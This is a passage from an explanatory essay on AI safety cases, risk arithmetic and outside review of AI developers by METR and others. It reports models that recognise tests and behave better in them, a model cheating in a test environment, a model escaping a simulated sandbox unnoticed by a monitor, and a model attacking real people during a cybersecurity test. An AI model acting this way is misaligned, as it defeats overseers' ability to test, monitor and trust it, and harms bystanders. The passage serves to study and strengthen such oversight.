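A representative sample can also miss a fault that is rarely triggered. Suppose the agent always misreads invoices that split the total over two pages, and that one invoice in 10,000 is split this way. A sample of 3,000 invoices has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. As Rushby explains, a software fault is certain to cause a failure whenever circumstances activate it, so the failure rate is the rate at which those circumstances arise. A fraudster who discovers the fault can raise that rate by sending split invoices every day. It can also rise without an attack if the bank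 offers the agent to new customers, such as landlords, who receive different kinds of invoice.

### Evaluation awareness

If a model can recognise tests, being tested affects how it behaves, and it is being tested in every trial. Three million trials would then put an upper bound only on how often the model fails when it suspects it is being tested.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. In 96 per cent of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or how often it acted differently as a result.

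A cautious bank could assume the worst case, in which the model behaves perfectly whenever it considers whether it is being tested. Only 4 per cent of the 3,000 clean trials, or 120, would then be informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

Another AISI experiment tested whether Mythos 5.2, with its safety protections switched off, could escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched its actions but not its written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45 per cent of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 per cent of all runs. A safety case that relies on the monitor should use the 45 per cent figure, because the monitor has to work when the model does try.

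The evidence about how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during its behavioural audit. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they linked its awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for doing little to estimate whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

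One small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and measured the effect in only one environment.

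In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was true. A developer therefore has to find out what the model takes the test to be about, or compare its test results with its behaviour in real use, rather than subtract a fixed amount from a good test score.

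Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if a badly behaved model would also have passed. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent would misuse its access, and the agent then passes a test that a trustworthy agent always passes. If an untrustworthy agent would pass only 5 per cent of the time, the chance of misuse falls to about 0.6 per cent. If an untrustworthy agent would recognise the test and pass 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 9 per cent.

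Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model suspects a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model's reasoning about simulations.

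### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case may also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate a small risk, they really calculate what the risk is if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

```
P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)
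```

Suppose a developer's argument implies a risk of one in a million, there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 per cent if it were. The first term is about one in a million and the second is one in ten thousand. The total is therefore about a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Other values give very different totals:

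| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 10% | About 1 in 100 |

The developer gains almost nothing by refining the calculation until it gives one in a billion, because an error in the reasoning is far more likely than that. The same problem applies to much smaller estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that a particle collider would cause a black-hole disaster.

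Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They treat this as a minimum because many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. Safety cases for AI are new and have had few readers, so a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is probably too low an estimate for most of them.

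If an argument puts the risk at one in a million, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be far higher. The objection that a mistake could just as well have made the estimate too high is therefore fair for a risk of 30 per cent, but not for one this small. A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the risk if the argument is flawed, and the totals in the table range from one in 500,000 to one in a hundred. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for correcting it.

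Decision-makers can respond by adding a safety margin. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to do this when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, according to Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception. The margin must account for the limits and uncertainties of their assessments. In the first row of the table, the margin would have to be a factor of a hundred.

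They can also ask for another argument. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk in the first row falls to about two in a million. But arguments about AI often share a premise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A model that behaves better whenever it detects signs of being watched could look good in all three. If the chance of such a shared fault is 0.5 per cent, the total risk can't fall below about one in 20,000, however many arguments of this kind the developer adds.

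A premise may also be true when a developer writes the case and false a few months later. Anthropic's August argument depended partly on its models being bad at reasoning without writing it down. When AISI tested models without written working, no earlier model could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student more than about six minutes. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. This doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about the models it assessed in August, but a developer who reused the argument for a newer model would have to test that premise again.

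### A correct proof and a doubtful world model

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model of the particular situation and the calculation. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough, so

```
P(A) = P(theory) · P(model, given the theory) · P(calculation)
```

A proof assistant improves only the last factor. If the three factors are 99.9, 95 and 99 per cent, the chance of a flaw is 6 per cent. A proof assistant might raise the last factor almost to 100 per cent, which would reduce the chance of a flaw to 5.1 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the world model.

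For the payment guard, let X be the event that a customer loses more than £100 in a day through the agent. If the proof is correct and the world model fits, X can't happen, so the first term of the formula for P(X) is zero. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent has a way of paying without the guard, and that if it does, 5 per cent of customers would suffer such a loss within a year. The risk to each customer is then 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand a year.

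The guard is still well worth having, since the risk would be 5 per cent without it. To reduce the remaining risk, the bank has to look for other ways the agent could pay, such as using a card number from an old email, because checking the proof again won't help. The average risk is also misleading. With a million customers, it comes to 1,000 losses a year, but the most likely number is zero, and there is a 2 per cent chance of about 50,000.

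Rushby describes the same difficulty in systems built to survive the failure of their parts. Many fail because a part breaks in a way their designers' assumptions did not cover. A proof requires designers to state exactly which failures the system can tolerate, so that somebody can estimate how likely the remaining failures are. He suggests that this should lead designers to assume as little as possible, even if the theorem sounds less impressive.

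Rushby also explains how a proof can support a lower failure rate than testing alone could. The idea comes from the statistician Bev Littlewood, who proposed estimating the probability that a simple program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Suppose the agent requests an excessive payment once in 10,000 requests, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the guard has any fault. Together they let through at most one excessive payment in ten million requests. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the guard is perfect doesn't depend on which request arrives, and the calculation already assumes that an imperfect guard fails every time it is needed. However, the 1 in 10,000 figure comes from tests of the agent, and it could be wrong if the agent recognized that it was being tested and behaved differently.

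### Putting a number on the whole case

The same approach can give one figure for the entire safety case, but the figure can be discouragingly low when the case has many claims. Suppose the bank is 95 per cent confident in each of the three claims about the payment agent. If the doubts are independent, the bank can multiply the three probabilities, which gives an 86 per cent chance that all the claims hold. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the bank can add them up, which gives a chance of at least 85 per cent. With a hundred claims at 99 per cent each, multiplying gives 37 per cent and adding up the doubts gives a lower limit of zero.

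Several reasons for the same claim can make it look better supported than it is if they rest on overlapping evidence. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that its models have no severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. It judges that two of them each make such misalignment "unlikely", that the other two each make it "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". If a reader starts from even odds and takes "unlikely" to mean 15 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" 30 per cent, four independent reasons bring the probability down to about 0.6 per cent. If all four reflect the same underlying evidence, it stays near 15 per cent. The right figure depends on how far the reasons overlap, which the verbal ratings don't show.

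Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the published methods for such calculations in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). The methods' inventors had usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, and had seldom tested them in experiments or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should rely on them to decide whether to use a critical system until there was better evidence that they work.

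A formula for calculating overall confidence can be misleading. Suppose a method averages the confidence in each claim, and the bank is 99 per cent sure of nine claims about fraud but only 10 per cent sure that the agent will pay the heating bill. The average is 90 per cent. If the bank adds ten more claims that it is 99 per cent sure of, the average rises to nearly 95 per cent, although the family's heating is no safer.

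In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an AI safety case. Their example was an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They had language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probability of each basic claim, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. This makes the process easy to repeat, but simulated experts may all share the faults of the model behind them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to get trustworthy numbers, though making the estimates helped improve the argument. Asking why one expert chose 60 per cent and another 95 is probably more useful than averaging the two.

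### Putting the argument into logic

Rushby's *Formalism in Safety Cases* leaves the strength of the evidence to people and has software check whether the conclusion follows. In his notation, the top of the payment agent's case might look like this:

```
hazards = {fraud, double_payment, missed_bill}

appropriate(claim, agent, household)
AND (FORALL h IN hazards: handles(agent, h))
IMPLIES safe(claim, agent, household)

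good_doc(trial_report) IMPLIES handles(agent, fraud)
```

The upper rule means that the agent is safe if the claim suits the system and its setting and the agent handles every listed hazard. The last line means that the agent handles fraud if the report on the trial is good enough. A theorem prover can't read the report, so reviewers who find it convincing add the statement good_doc(trial_report), which the prover takes as true.

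If nobody has given a reason to believe that the agent handles missed bills, the prover can't derive "safe", which reveals the gap. Software can also look for contradictions, which could otherwise let the prover derive that the agent is safe. A rule that a total can't be smaller than any of its parts would flag the clash that thezvi noticed between two of Anthropic's ratings.

Rushby entered a small published example into a prover called PVS, which checked the argument in seconds and listed every human judgement the conclusion relied on. Reviewers can use such a list to decide what to examine most closely, much as they can use Lean's list of axioms for a proof. They can also withdraw one judgement and check whether the conclusion still follows.

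In 2010 Rushby didn't know whether faulty logic was a serious danger in real safety cases. Other researchers had found bad reasoning in several, and theorem provers had often revealed flaws in his own arguments that he had considered "cast iron". He suggested imagining a sound case changed slightly so that it no longer holds, and asking whether a human reviewer would notice. A bank could easily try this on its own reviewers.

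Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in safety cases, later developed these ideas into a method called Assurance 2.0, which Barrett and colleagues used. It treats the argument as a logical proof, and authors have to justify any step where the supporting claims don't obviously guarantee the conclusion. They judge evidence partly by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which is why the test that an untrustworthy agent could pass was so uninformative. They also record defeaters and any remaining doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby deny that a single number can express confidence in a case, and ask instead for an argument so thorough that new information would be unlikely to change the decision. That will be hard for a developer that expects its next model to be better at recognising tests.

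Logic can't establish that the premises are true. If the bank forgets to list missed bills as a hazard, the prover will accept the shorter list and still conclude that the agent is safe. Logic also can't detect that a word has changed its meaning. The trial may have counted a message as "read" when the customer opened it, while in the argument "read" has to mean that she noticed the fraudulent payment. If both premises use the symbol "read", every step is valid, but a customer who opens her messages without looking at them can still lose £100 a day for months.

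## Reviewing a developer's safety case from outside

The people who wrote the payment agent's safety case work for the bank, and their managers want to launch the agent. The bank can ask an outsider to review the case. This is a form of independent verification, which means checking by people who did not produce a claim and do not depend on its being accepted. How much the review is worth depends on choices that the bank often makes before the reviewer starts:

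| Question | Weaker choice | Stronger choice | What the weaker choice can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | The bank | A regulator or an insurer | The bank picked somebody lenient |
| What may she see? | The finished safety case | The trial's raw records, and staff in private | The trial left out customers who complained |
| May she run her own tests? | No | Yes, on the agent that customers will get | The bank's test software had a fault |
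| Who controls the text? | The bank can block the review | The bank can remove only secrets, and she can say that it did | The review was unfavourable |
| What do readers get? | Her verdict | The evidence behind it | She misjudged the evidence |
| What follows a bad finding? | Whatever the bank decides | A duty to fix the fault or delay the launch | The fault is still there |

The power to block a review does the most harm when nobody knows that the review exists. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of approving an unsafe agent. If the bank secretly hires three reviewers who judge independently, and publishes only the most favourable review, the chance that it can publish an approval rises to 66 per cent. If the bank has to announce each appointment, customers will notice when a review is missing.

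### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk. Its access and Anthropic's control over the text varied from one review to the next:

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full report, an internal review, sample test data, and answers in writing and in calls | A check for secrets, which changed nothing | Agreed that the risk was very low |
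| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The full report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto; METR reworded one point | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | An internal review, the questions in a staff survey and some monitoring results | Redaction and veto; Anthropic used neither | Agreed that the risk was very low, but rejected the argument |
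| October 2026: misalignment, in the August report | Only the internal version of the report | Redaction and veto; Anthropic used neither | Agreed that the risk was low |
| November 2026: automated research, in the August report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

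The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), began with a draft of the report by Bowman and colleagues. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model penalised this way may learn to misbehave without writing about it, in which case a monitor that reads its reasoning will miss the misbehaviour.

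Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the finished report couldn't have found this mistake, because the evidence was inside the company.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that a false answer might show up as a contradiction. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency in it. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model.

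Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about what a model can hide. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR answered that concealing a bad motive might not be a complex task. In METR's view, training could have taught the model to recognise tests and behave well in them by something like instinct, without any written reasoning. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

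METR also questioned the evidence from models that researchers had trained to misbehave, which Anthropic would use again in August 2026. Auditors had caught behaviours that were common, strange and easy to trigger, which is weak evidence that they would catch a rare or subtle one.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR published two reviews of the same Anthropic report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a version that Anthropic had revised after reading METR's comments. The revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR nevertheless recommends the other review, which covers the original version. The original is better evidence of how well a developer reasons without help, and a reviewer who has helped repair an argument is partly reviewing her own work.

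METR's main concern was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's tests and behaved better in them. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some of the misbehaviour that METR knew about, so it might also have missed more serious misbehaviour. METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

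Some of the most useful exchanges were private. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable of sabotage than its published score suggested. This slightly eased METR's concern about that result, but also made it a little more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had carried out the January break-in during a test, not in public use, and Anthropic's first search missed it. Anthropic came across the transcripts while assembling material to share with METR. A review can therefore help before the reviewer reads anything, because preparing for it requires the developer to go through its own records.

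Anthropic had the right to veto the March review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. METR has said it wants to limit such rights to redaction in future.

### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting the argument

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers the risk that a model could carry out research and development (R&D) without people, in AI itself or in fields such as biology. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low, arguing that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to support this claim, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

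The survey asked whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero.

Five participants initially gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with only those five, and four changed their answer to "unlikely" while the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up only with people who gave high answers could lower the number who held that belief but not raise it. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

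The survey also had a gap that better answers would not have filled. AI could progress dangerously fast even if no model had automated the whole job. For example, a model might run every experiment and analyse every result while people only chose the direction of the research.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. These judgments are consistent because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. METR had other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

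The survey might have contributed little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerously capable. If the survey would reassure her 95 per cent of the time for a harmless model and 80 per cent of the time for a dangerous one, a reassuring result lowers her estimate only to about 17 per cent. If a dangerous model would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through months of public use without anyone noticing what it could do, a few months without such a discovery would then lower her estimate to about 1 per cent.

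But a developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't have months of public use as evidence, and a model that stays inside the company never will. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and would probably have rated some problems "critical", its term for flaws serious enough that it would reject the conclusion. By the end of April, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

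METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the software improvements in the survey question as "modest", and it updated its review to account for these changes. It dropped one significant issue and one minor one, including its only complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence. It still judged the argument inadequate, because clearer wording couldn't make the survey more informative.

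### The two reviews of the August 2026 report

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. They worked only from the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, they questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether the stated evidence supports a rating, but not whether the evidence is accurate.

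The November review was very different. As the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, Anthropic had kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction because its best tests had become too easy. METR could look for other evidence, and Anthropic gave it figures on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts, and interviews with staff (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

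In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup.

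The review appeared almost four months after that date. At twice the earlier pace, four months bring roughly as much progress as eight months used to, so a verdict on July's models is a weaker guide to November's than it would have been at the earlier pace.

METR published its data in a longer companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

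The October review had no redactions, but its reviewers had much less access. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a review that draws on little confidential information needs few of them. Still, METR says that much of the evidence redacted in November had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one fits best. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full report.

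### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trained its models and the finished models. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started and named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

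Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic had held such a veto over several of METR's earlier reviews. Reviewers who work on site may also hear about problems that nobody thought to put in a report.

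Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the industry, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

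Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use) for evaluations, research and engineering. Whether this amounts to operational dependence is debatable.

METR called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate even though Anthropic held a veto, so its record is better than the objection about social ties suggests. But the criticism had little consequence for Anthropic, because METR accepted the conclusion. A harder test would come if METR judged a risk to be high just before an important release. Gyges is right that METR would have no power to delay it and that Anthropic could end the arrangement.

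OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei by pledging the same kind of access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose work Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and expects to test its monitors as well.
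- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

OpenAI gives each outside evaluator access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but says they get less access than employees do. He says OpenAI seems to be retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies committed to working with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks that claim is plausible, but he also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

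An evaluator's access affects what she can find. With an employee's access, she can follow an unexpected clue into another team's records, but if she has access only to a selected training run, she has to ask for those records, and the company then learns what she suspects.

Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but also lets it keep some true ones from the public. For example, if an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for a week, but Apollo can't find the log and OpenAI won't confirm the story,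 Apollo can't tell readers what she said. It can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

### Evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra of METR would rather have outsiders investigate and produce evidence, as scientists do, than try to confirm or refute a safety case. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

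METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. Reviewers who begin with their own question, as METR did, are less likely to overlook a danger just because the developer left it out of the safety case.

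Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much evidence as they can. Rival companies rarely share technical details in private, so they learn from each other mainly through public documents. Outside scientists, who have less to gain than the companies from rapid progress, could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Six weeks after Cotra wrote this, METR had to publish its study of Anthropic without most of its best evidence. Her proposal will therefore work only if companies accept some commercial loss or somebody has the authority to overrule them.

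Ratings such as "very low" have no agreed definition, but many claims inside a safety case are precise enough to check. METR found that Anthropic had misreported one of 16 survey answers, and that Anthropic's first statement about pressure on the model's reasoning was doubtful. Outsiders can check claims like these now, while researchers work out how to measure the larger risk.

### Whether companies act on what reviewers find

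*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines what happens after outsiders report a problem with an AI system. The Belfer Center published it in November 2026. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluations that were published between March 2023 and August 2026 and covered advanced AI models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard by the companies' own published standards, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

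They found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company for 154 of the 179 (86 per cent). A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

These figures don't show that companies ignored 86 per cent of the warnings. A company may fix a fault quietly to avoid drawing attackers to it, or fix it without saying who reported it. But a customer can't rely on a repair that nobody has documented, and an evaluator who never hears back doesn't know whether to test again.

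Another limit of outside review is that a developer can respond by improving its safety case without making the system safer. Anthropic responded to many of the points in METR's reviews, but mostly by improving the wording or reasoning of its reports, which wouldn't count as a response in the Belfer study. Similarly, if the bank's reviewer objects that the trial used volunteers, the bank could make its safety case more accurate by adding the word "volunteers" and leave the agent unchanged.

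### Legal powers and legal duties

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority to demand documents and protection from dismissal by a bank that dislikes the findings. The Belfer study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends similar formal rules on access, companies' responses and repairs, and later checks that the repairs worked.

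Legal powers would deal with revocable access and unanswered findings. A regulator or court could also decide whether a redaction protects a real trade secret. But a reviewer with legal powers would still need a way to recognise a dangerous model, and Cotra's point about missing methods applies to officials as much as to charities. A regulator could still demand evidence before anyone has agreed on a standard for judging it.

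California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies a role in verifying what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

SB 53 does not require an outside review. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. These developers must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could probably comply by saying so. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements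 about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers that redact a published document must keep the full version for five years.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders test models that could pose large-scale risks, and must give the testers adequate access, information and time.

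The code lets a developer skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified testers, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code requires outsiders to test the model but not to review the developer's whole argument. The developer sends that argument to the European Commission's AI Office in a report on the model.

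Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of such models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without an invitation from the developer, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

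## Testing an alignment proposal before relying on it

Regulators and embedded evaluators examine particular models. But if the supplier of the payment agent tells the bank that the agent is honest because of how the supplier trained it, the bank needs to know whether the training method works. Such a method is an alignment proposal, a method meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. A flaw in it can affect every model a developer trains with it. Some proposals are also meant for systems whose work people could no longer judge directly, and once such a system exists, it may be too late to discover a flaw in the proposal.

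People who did not invent a method can check it in four ways:

| Procedure | What goes in | What counts as failure | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for counterexamples on paper | A description of the method | One coherent situation in which the method produces a dishonest system | That no such situation exists, and that the method works in practice |
| Proof | A precise version of the method and a list of assumptions | A mistake in the proof | That the assumptions hold for real models and real people |
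| Blind trial | Models with planted flaws, ideally mixed with sound ones | Auditors miss a flaw or accuse a sound model | That auditors would find flaws nobody planted |
| Re-test by outsiders | A published method, with its code or models | Outsiders defeat the method or get different results | That nobody will find a better attack |

### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center treats the search for a training method as a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would produce a bad system. The breaker only has to show that the situation is possible, not that it is likely. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied this game to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

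In their example, an AI system called SmartVault guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. One such sequence might replace the diamond with a fake. The predictor must have some information about the swap, because it correctly forecast the resulting video. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra output of the model that truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

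The builder first proposes to train the reporter on simple scenarios, where people are sure of the answer, and hopes that it will also be honest in complicated ones. The breaker points out that training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. They would answer the question about the diamond like this:

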